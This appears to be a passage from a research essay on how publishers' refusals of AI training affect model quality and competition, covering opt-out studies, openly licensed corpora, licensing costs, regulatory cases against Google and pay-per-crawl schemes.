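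Apertus was also weak at maths and programming. The chat version of the 70B model averaged 54.4 on tests of these skills, compared with 74.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most competing models had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers.

Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, added that kind of practice (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). Its developers kept applying opt-outs retroactively and continued training the original models, using 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B version and 2 trillion more for the 70B. They also added an optional mode in which the models reason before answering, which raised the 8B model's maths scores by up to 20 points. Much of the earlier weakness therefore probably had little to do with refused web pages.

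The new 8B model outperforms comparable fully open models on knowledge, cultural questions and following instructions, and it also beats the open-weight models in the comparison on following instructions. But Xu and colleagues say that fully open models in general still trail open-weight ones, and that the most capable models are available only through their developers' own services.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

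Using only openly licensed text excludes much more of the web than respecting opt-outs does, because most web pages have neither an opt-out nor an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents, old books and wikis. They also transcribed 1.1 million YouTube videos whose makers had chosen a CC BY licence. They left out works whose licences forbid commercial use, so a textbook under OpenStax's current licence doesn't qualify.

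To test the quality of the text, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most tests. The Common Pile model scored highest on MMLU and school science questions, but did much worse on tests of everyday situations and physical common sense. They cite research suggesting that one of the everyday tests depends heavily on text about hobbies and sports, tutorials and personal blogs. The Common Pile mostly lacks such text, since people who write about their hobbies rarely think to add an open licence.

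The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, roughly matched Llama 2 7B and others with the same budget. These comparison models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

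Kandpal and colleagues rightly say that a model with 18 times as much training isn't a fair comparison. But a developer limited to the Common Pile couldn't close the gap just by paying for more computing. The corpus holds about 1 trillion tokens by one count, so training on 36 trillion would mean going through it about 36 times. Training for the second Comma model already repeated some sources up to 16 times, and the researchers expect diminishing returns from such repetition.

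*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset about twice as large, with about 2 trillion tokens and many more languages, and two small models trained on it. The larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost level with the 79.9% of Google's Gemma 3 1B. It scored 52.6% on a test of choosing the right ending for a story, where Gemma scored 59.4% and guessing would give 50%. Langlais and colleagues say the corpus is currently large enough only for small models.

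Later projects have also kept their models small. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile. It beat other open models of its size but not the 7B Comma models. *Mimir* (2026) presents English and Danish models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, trained without any web-scale corpus. They are good at reasoning and following instructions, but their developers warn that they may know less about subjects the training data barely covers. The developers can use part of that data only because the EU lets research institutions mine text, so a company might not be able to train a model the same way.

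### Recent facts, specialist subjects and smaller languages

Openly licensed text tends to be old. Much of Common Corpus consists of books and newspapers whose copyright has expired, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. A model can learn grammar and storytelling from them, but not a programming language released this year.

Opt-outs affect a model's knowledge of recent facts more gradually. Unless a developer applies them retroactively, as Apertus does, it loses only what a site publishes after opting out, so the loss starts close to zero and grows each year. Fan and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding back news sites that had opted out, even on questions about recent events, but their corpus ended around the time of the opt-outs, so they couldn't measure the effect of a site being closed to crawlers for five years. Retrieval can supply some of the missing facts if the site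 allows it.

In specialist subjects, openly licensed copies could replace some of the text that opt-outs remove. Fan and colleagues filtered out nine medical sites, including BioMed Central, which publishes research under open licences. The Common Pile includes openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, a public archive, so a developer could respect robots.txt and still use many similar articles.

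*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measures how such limits affect fine-tuning. Using only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles, instead of all 2,657, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which is small given that almost half the articles were removed. Some of that drop may come from having fewer examples, whatever their licence.

Some smaller languages could lose much more text than the averages suggest. Apertus lost a smaller share of its non-English text (4%) than of its English text, but that 4% is an average across more than 1,800 languages. A language with only a handful of good newspapers could lose a large part of its edited text if two of them opted out. Openly licensed text is also scarce in smaller languages. Common Corpus has at least 10 billion tokens in only nine languages, and the Common Pile is mostly English.

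Caution about licences can shrink the supply of training data further. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch collection that leaves out all share-alike text in case a model counts as an adaptation of its training data. This rules out anything under Wikipedia's licence, although Wikipedia's volunteers never refused training. For a language with few other free sources, such caution may well exclude more text than opt-outs do.

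### Unreliable news sites refuse less often

Respecting opt-outs also changes which news sites remain in the training data. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compare 3,179 reputable news sites with 493 misinformation sites, all of which had a robots.txt file. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so was 23% in September 2023.

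Suppose 60 of 100 reputable sites and 9 of 100 misinformation sites bar a crawler. If the crawler obeys, it can still collect 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, so the share of misinformation sites rises from 50% to about 70%.

That is the worst case, because few crawlers are on every site's block list. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites barred GPTBot, so it would keep about 47 of every 100 reputable sites and 95 of every 100 misinformation sites. The study also included more reputable sites than misinformation sites. With its actual numbers, misinformation sites would go from 13% of the total to 26% in the worst case. These figures count sites, not articles, and the study's list doesn't include every news site.

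Reputable and misinformation sites differ much less in how often they block crawlers at the server. When the researchers visited under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused to serve the page. The skew therefore mainly affects developers who obey robots.txt. A developer who ignored the file would lose about the same share of each group to server blocks.

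Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine any training data or models, so they can't say whether chatbots have become less accurate as a result. Developers can prevent much of the damage by excluding known misinformation sites or giving more weight to reliable ones. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational pages probably has some of this effect already, which may be why removing the news made so little difference in that corpus. The skew is more worrying for a developer who collects raw news pages and does little filtering.

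### Why did frontier models keep improving?

The leading models improved quickly through 2026, while refusals continued to rise. There are three main explanations. The refusals may not have kept the text out of the training data, developers may have replaced it, or developers may not have needed it.

Even if training crawlers obey robots.txt, text that publishers have refused to allow for training can still reach a model through older crawls, archives and republished copies. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored high on the New York Times questions, which suggests that both had learned a lot about the events in those articles from some source.

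Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up an OpenAI test of obscure facts to make a Google benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*. At one step they removed 809 of 2,664 questions because the sites that supplied the answers had used opt-out controls from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 54.4 to 55.0. If the score were a simple average, which is only roughly true, Gemini would have scored about 53 on the removed questions. This suggests that it answered questions based on the opted-out sites almost as well as the others.

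This doesn't show that Google ignored anyone's refusal. Some of those sites may have refused only OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google may have collected others before they opted out. The same facts may also appear on other sites. But the cleaned-up test now measures the effect of refusals poorly, because a model could lose everything it had learned from the refusing sites and still get the same score.

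The second explanation is that developers can replace the text they lose. AI companies have bought access to text from Reddit and Stack Overflow, though not every developer can afford such deals. Developers can also train on synthetic text, which an AI model writes. For example, a model might turn a textbook chapter into 500 questions and answers, or solve thousands of maths problems while a program removes the wrong solutions.

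Synthetic text works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming. It's a poor source of new facts. A model that has never seen the results of a medical trial can't work them out by writing more text about medicine. If the model learned the results from a page whose owner had refused AI training, its synthetic text passes the page's content on to any model trained on it, whose developer may never have visited the site.

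Developers of open models disagree about whether it's acceptable to use other models to prepare training data. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because it's unclear whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The developers of a Japanese model, described in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), do use other models, but only those with suitable open-source licences. They exclude GPT, Claude and Llama, which avoids breaking those models' terms of use. But an open licence on a model doesn't show that its developers respected refusals when they collected its training data. Even Apertus has this problem, because its developers used Alibaba's Qwen3 and a scoring model based on Llama to judge its answers during chat training. Text whose owners had refused AI training may therefore have influenced Apertus indirectly.

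The third explanation, that developers didn't need the refused text, has the best experimental support, but only for general ability in small models. Fan and colleagues removed 8% of a corpus, and the average score hardly changed. Apertus 1.5 also shows how much a model can gain from practice and reasoning without new web pages.

All three explanations are probably partly right, for different kinds of text. Models could most likely learn general language skills without the refused pages, because so many other pages can be used to learn the same skills. Practice on problems with checkable answers can account for much of the progress in maths and programming. Old copies and paid access seem more important for facts that only a few sites publish, and refusals could do the most harm to models' knowledge of these facts as the old copies age.

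Frontier models have kept improving despite site owners' refusals to allow training on their content, but those refusals may still have made the models worse than they would have been. If better methods and more computing add 12 points to a new model's score and missing data takes away 2, the public sees a gain of 10 and can't tell that it would have been 12.

A large AI company could measure the loss without training a second model from scratch. It could take one partly trained model and finish training it twice, once with the refused sites and once without, as Fan and colleagues did with their small model. The most useful test questions would cover facts that the refusing sites published after they opted out and that hardly anyone else has repeated.

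## Who can still train a frontier model?

Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, mainly because of the cost of computing. Refusals make it harder for newcomers, though probably not by much so far. But some critics of refusals fear that if sites stop free crawling, rich companies will buy the text they need and everyone else will have to do without it.

### The incumbency argument

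Spelled out, the argument that refusals favour established companies has four premises:

1. The refused text makes a real difference to a frontier model.
2. Established companies can get that text or a good substitute.
3. Newcomers can get neither.
4. Text, not computing power, is what keeps newcomers from the frontier.

If all of this is true, site owners who refuse AI training are protecting the companies many of them want to resist. Without the claim about computing power, the argument shows only that refusals raise newcomers' costs, not that newcomers would reach the frontier if every site allowed training.

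Nobody has measured whether the text that sites withhold from AI training matters to a frontier model. In small models, obeying opt-outs hardly changed general test scores, though it may have reduced medical knowledge. Withheld text most plausibly matters for specialist facts that only a few sites publish.

### Where established companies get text

The cheapest training text is text that someone collected before the website refused consent. Common Crawl's archive is free, so a start-up can download the same 2019 pages as Google. American news publishers want Common Crawl to delete that archive. If it did, newcomers would lose the free copy while companies that had already downloaded the pages would keep them, which could strengthen the companies the publishers are fighting.

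Companies with many users also have text that nobody else can crawl. Chatbot conversations show what people ask for, which answers they reject and how they correct mistakes. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead of open-weight models by training directly on this feedback. Website opt-outs barely affect this data, and a newcomer has none of it until it attracts users.

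Google has a further advantage in its search crawler, which few sites can block without losing many visitors. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites Cloudflare data in which Google supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits. Cloudflare also found that in mid-2026 Google's crawlers requested about five pages for each visitor Google sent back, compared with about 190 for Perplexity, several hundred for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. These ratios may overstate the imbalance, because visits from apps often don't show where they came from.

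Cloudflare estimates that Google can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the estimate. Google's advantage is also clearer in AI search answers than in training Gemini, because sites can use Google-Extended to refuse that training.

Printed books are available to anyone who can pay for them. In the United States, one judge has found that training on purchased and scanned books was fair use. If a developer bought a million second-hand books at $10 each, with about 100,000 tokens per book, it would get about 100 billion tokens for $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Licensing them would cost far more. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors a three-year AI training deal worth $5,000 a title, split between author and publisher. At that price, a million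 titles would cost $5 billion.

A well-funded start-up could buy the second-hand books. But their 100 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 15 trillion used to train the Swiss model Apertus, and old books contain nothing about software released this year.

### What licences cost

AI companies rarely publish what they pay for text, so most known prices come from press reports and company filings. The Wall Street Journal reported the prices of OpenAI's deal with News Corp and Amazon's deal with the New York Times. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, disclosed its initial fee from Microsoft.

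Computing costs far more. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The commitments run to 2045. *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, which averages about $191 million a day.

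| Agreement | Reported price | Time Anthropic takes to pay that much for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's data contracts, early 2024 | $203 million over two to three years | About a day |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million over five years, partly in credits | About 31 hours |
| New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20 to 25 million a year | About three hours |
| Informa and Microsoft, 2024 | Over $10 million as an initial fee | Just over an hour |
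| Anthropic's settlement with book authors, 2025 | $1.5 billion | About eight days |

The settlement isn't a licence, but it shows what a large company can pay for a legal mistake and still carry on.

Anthropic also uses its computers to serve customers, so these commitments cover more than training one model. Suppose only a tenth of the year's payments, about $7 billion, went to training. Twenty licences the size of News Corp's would cost $1 billion a year, a seventh of that amount. This is a real expense, but a company with that training budget could probably afford it.

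One such licence would take half the budget of a start-up with $100 million a year, leaving far too little to train a frontier model. Negotiating is also expensive, and a small developer has less to offer a publisher than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

There is therefore strong evidence that established companies can get text. They can't buy all of it, because some owners won't sell and millions of small sites have nobody to negotiate for them. But their competitors can't get most of the text they can't buy either.

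### Can newcomers get the same text?

Newcomers can still get some of the text that sites now withhold from AI crawlers by using old crawls, openly licensed copies and pages that other people have republished. This weakens the argument that the restrictions favor incumbents. Newcomers have also benefited from being obscure, since sites in the 2024 audit blocked smaller developers' crawlers far less often than OpenAI's.

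That advantage is likely to shrink. Under the shared opt-out announced in October 2026, a site refuses every participating developer at once. A new company that honours the signal would have no access to those sites from its first day, while older companies would keep what they had already collected. A start-up could ignore the signal, but it would need money for lawyers if a site sued.

Another way to get the content of refused pages is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. American labs accuse Chinese ones of relying on it. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes growing pressure in the autumn of 2026, when three US security agencies took action, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts to stop distillation. Chinese labs released few notable models for about two months, which critics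 took as a sign that the new defences had worked.

Then the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. 佘 treats this as proof that Chinese models don't depend on distillation, and Moonshot says the gains in the earlier Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's architecture. The release is fairly weak evidence either way, because Moonshot could have collected answers from other companies' models before the defences went up, or got around the defences. It could also have made the improvements without using those models.

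Newcomers are mainly short of licensed archives, conversations with users, and recent text from sites that refuse AI training. Exclusive deals would make this much worse, since newcomers couldn't then buy the same text at any price. Reddit has sold access to both Google and OpenAI, so at least its deals aren't exclusive.

### Computing power is the larger obstacle

Apertus is the best evidence that newcomers can still get enough text. After respecting opt-outs, its developers still had about as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1, though they may have lacked certain specialist pages.

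The price of computing also puts small buyers at a disadvantage. Nolan reports that Anthropic says computing bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals. Anthropic blamed these purchases for most of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up that can't sign a multi-year contract would have to pay the higher rate for all its computing, and it wouldn't have Anthropic's $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit to fall back on.

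Access to text could become a bigger obstacle if better methods make it much cheaper to train a good model. More organisations would then be able to afford the computing, and access to recent specialist text would matter more. This hasn't happened at the frontier yet.

### Why are open-weight models only months behind?

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked up when a public closed model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, only because another 29 days had passed.

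| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models don't look shut out of the frontier on either measure. If refusals had cut their developers off from essential text, the lag should have grown steadily since 2024, but Raschka's figures show no such trend.

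But the lag doesn't measure the effect of refusals, because most of the recent change came from a different stage of training. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot gave it much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A model can improve this way without training on any new web pages.

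A short lag could also mean that a lab had trained on closed models' answers, or on pages whose owners had refused permission. Raschka's comparison can't separate these cases from a lab that obeyed every opt-out and made up for the missing data with better methods. It also leaves out private models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with those.

Amazon's result is another reason not to rank developers' access to text by how far their models lag. Amazon is one of the world's richest companies and has a licence from the New York Times, but its open-weight model Ergo was still about six months behind the frontier on December 3, twice as far as Kimi.

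### Who has what

Organisations that might train a frontier model face different combinations of these problems. The entries for start-ups and universities are inferences from prices and the law, because nobody seems to have surveyed what text these groups can get.

| Organisation | Text that others lack | What refusals cost it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search crawls, YouTube, users' data, licences | Gemini training on sites that block Google-Extended | Competition law |
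| Other large US labs | Licences, users' conversations, scanned books | Recent pages from sites that block them | The cost of computing, which they can still finance |
| Chinese open-weight labs | Their own users' data | Unknown, because it depends on whether they obey | Less computing power and money |
| Start-ups | Little at first | Recent specialist text, unless they buy it | The cost of computing, then licences |
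| Public projects | Sometimes public archives | About 8% of English text for Apertus | Computing budgets |
| Universities | In the EU, a right to mine for research despite opt-outs | Pages behind technical blocks | Computing budgets |

The research exception in EU law gives universities better access than start-ups to text whose owners have refused AI training. Start-ups can't easily get the same access, because the exception doesn't cover commercial development. Yet universities are further from training a frontier model, so their problem is clearly not a lack of permission.

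Among these organisations, start-ups have the most to lose from refusals. They have to follow the rules for commercial developers but have neither a large company's licences nor a public project's funding. But most don't need to train a frontier model from scratch. A start-up can take a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and train it further for a particular job, which requires far less text and computing, although the start-up then depends on other developers continuing to release good models.

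### Competition cases against Google

Regulators in Britain and the EU have begun to address Google's use of search content for AI. Their measures so far have mostly strengthened publishers, which doesn't necessarily help rival developers.

On June 3, 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews. The CMA could do so because it had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, meaning substantial and entrenched market power. Stan (2026), in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*, reports that publishers who opt out won't lose search ranking. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. It has nine months to make all the changes and must report on its compliance every six months for the first year.

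The CMA initially proposed an opt-out from training AI models outside Google Search, according to the law firm Kennedys. After consultation, the CMA also required an opt-out from fine-tuning. The British Copyright Council reads the final decision as covering both training and fine-tuning for news publishers. It adds that Google must give these publishers data on how people engage with their material in AI features.

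The CMA wants publishers to have more bargaining power, and the requirement should help, because a publisher that can refuse AI Overviews without disappearing from search can ask Google to pay for its text. The requirement removes a privilege that Google had, but it doesn't give anyone else access to the text. If Google buys a licence, a smaller rival may still be unable to afford one.

The European Commission's investigation of Google deals more directly with rival developers. The Commission opened it formally on December 9, 2025, to examine Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) reports that the Commission suspects Google of imposing unfair terms on publishers and creators, and of giving itself privileged access that puts other AI developers at a disadvantage. Competition commissioner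 Teresa Ribera raised both points in a statement that DW quotes. YouTube is an example of privileged access because its terms forbid outsiders to crawl videos that Google can use.

According to PYMNTS, the European Publishers Council complained to the Commission that Google's control of search lets it keep using publishers' content without licensing it. In the summer of 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's opt-out, due August 28. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the replies may determine whether the opt-out is enough. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the five groups then added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France that July. Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

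In July 2026, the European Commission also ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open Android to rival AI services, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). It issued the order under the Digital Markets Act, which sets special rules for the largest platforms. Rival search engines and AI chatbots will get daily search records for five years at prices based on cost. Google tried to leave out more than 90% of the unique queries but failed, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026).

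This should help a rival work out which pages answer a question, which could improve its retrieval. It does much less for training, because a record of what people searched for doesn't contain the pages they found. It also can't fix the shortage of computing power. In a joint paper summarised by PPC Land, EU regulators identified data and infrastructure as connected areas where the largest platforms may gain advantages that nobody else can match.

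### Paying for each page

Several schemes would let developers pay for pages that they now take for free or can't get at all. Cloudflare has tested one called Pay Per Crawl since July 2025. A site owner can allow, charge or block each crawler that Cloudflare recognises. When a crawler asks for a page that costs money, Cloudflare's server answers with the HTTP status code 402, which means "payment required". If the crawler's operator agrees to the price, Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site owner.

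Cloudflare began to change this scheme within a year. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare's newer experiment, Pay Per Use, pays publishers when their content appears in an answer, because the number of pages fetched is a poor measure of their value. This suits retrieval, but a site would earn nothing from a page used only for training.

Chowdhury's own proposal, terms.txt, doesn't require a company like Cloudflare in the middle. The owner publishes a file that sets a rule and a price for each purpose. In the sample file, search is free and training costs $0.002 a page:

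```
Path: /articles/
Purpose: search      allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai    charge 0.002 USD/request
Purpose: archive     allow use=full
```

The crawler signs each request with its operator's key and states how the page will be used. The site's server checks the signature, the stated use and any payment before it sends the page, then issues a signed receipt. In Chowdhury's tests, this added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds per request, so the technical overhead is small.

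At the sample price, a large lab could easily pay. Suppose a developer needs 15 trillion tokens, an average page has 1,000 tokens, and the developer's filters keep one page in ten. It would have to fetch 150 billion pages, which would cost $300 million if every site charged. If only 8% of pages carried a charge, the total would be $24 million, about what Anthropic spends on infrastructure in three hours. A start-up might manage $24 million with difficulty, but most university research groups could not pay anything close to that. The developer also has to pay for a page before it can judge the page's quality, so in this example nine-tenths of the money goes to pages it discards.

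An owner could avoid shutting out universities, because terms.txt has separate categories for research and archives. But a signature proves who made a declaration, not that it is true, so a company could fetch pages as research and train a product on them. Chowdhury acknowledges this and leaves what happens to a page after delivery to contracts, audits and the threat of losing access.

### Collective licences and shared collections

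A group of web publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL) in September 2025. A site using RSL links to machine-readable licence terms from robots.txt and can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee each time a model uses its content in an answer. Site owners can also join a nonprofit collective that negotiates licences for all its members, much as music societies license songs to radio stations.

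A collective could help small sites and small developers, because neither has the staff to negotiate thousands of separate contracts. Whether small developers could afford it depends on how the collective sets its prices. Compare a flat fee of $10 million a year with a charge of 1% of revenue, using Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion as a guide to a full year:

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Flat fee | 1% of revenue |
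|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $68 billion | $10 million | $680 million |
| Start-up | $5 million | $10 million | $50,000 |
| University project | None | $10 million | Nothing |

The flat fee would keep out nearly everyone except the largest companies. The revenue charge would leave room for smaller ones, but it would raise little from a company that gives its model away and earns its money elsewhere. Even $680 million, divided equally among the 15.9 million domains in C4, comes to only about $43 per domain.

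Developers also need a reason to sign. In the United States, a company that expects to win on fair use has little incentive to pay for public pages unless the sites can block it. A collective has more leverage in the EU, where a valid reservation means a commercial developer needs a licence.

A public data trust would buy or collect text once and offer it to many developers under agreed rules. In June 2025, Harvard University's Institutional Data Initiative released a shared collection of almost a million old library books, with about 242 billion tokens. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the project, so large companies don't always oppose sharing.

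Recent text would cost more. Twenty licences at News Corp's price come to $1 billion a year, which a university can't afford but a large government or the EU could. Publishers would probably ask a trust for more than they ask one company, because they would lose every developer who used the trust as a customer. They might accept less if the trust served only noncommercial research, but then its text couldn't help a start-up compete with Google. A trust that concentrated on medicine, law and smaller languages, where replacement text is scarce, would likely get more for its money than one that tried to cover the whole web.

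### Free access also favours the largest firms

The opposing case is that open pages help the largest firms most, because a company with more computers can train on more text and one with more customers earns more from each improvement. If free web text added 1% to every developer's revenue, the large lab would gain $680 million a year and the start-up $50,000, based on the figures above.

History gives this view some support. By mid-2023, a few companies already led the field, even though very few sites refused AI crawlers and access to the web had been nearly free for years. Large companies paid almost nothing for this data, while volunteer sites such as Wikipedia paid for the servers that supplied it.

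This is a good objection to the view that open access alone would spread frontier training more widely, but it is a weaker argument for charging everyone. Free text is worth less in dollars to a start-up than to a large lab, but the start-up may not be able to exist without it, whereas the large lab could pay. A flat price per page would therefore harm the start-up more, even though the large lab would pay more in total.

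The two sides disagree less if the price depends on a developer's size or purpose. A site could charge large commercial developers, give researchers free access and ask start-ups for a share of revenue. Wikimedia already does something similar by giving its text to everyone and selling faster delivery to heavy users. Robots.txt can't express such terms, so most sites would need a scheme like terms.txt to try this.
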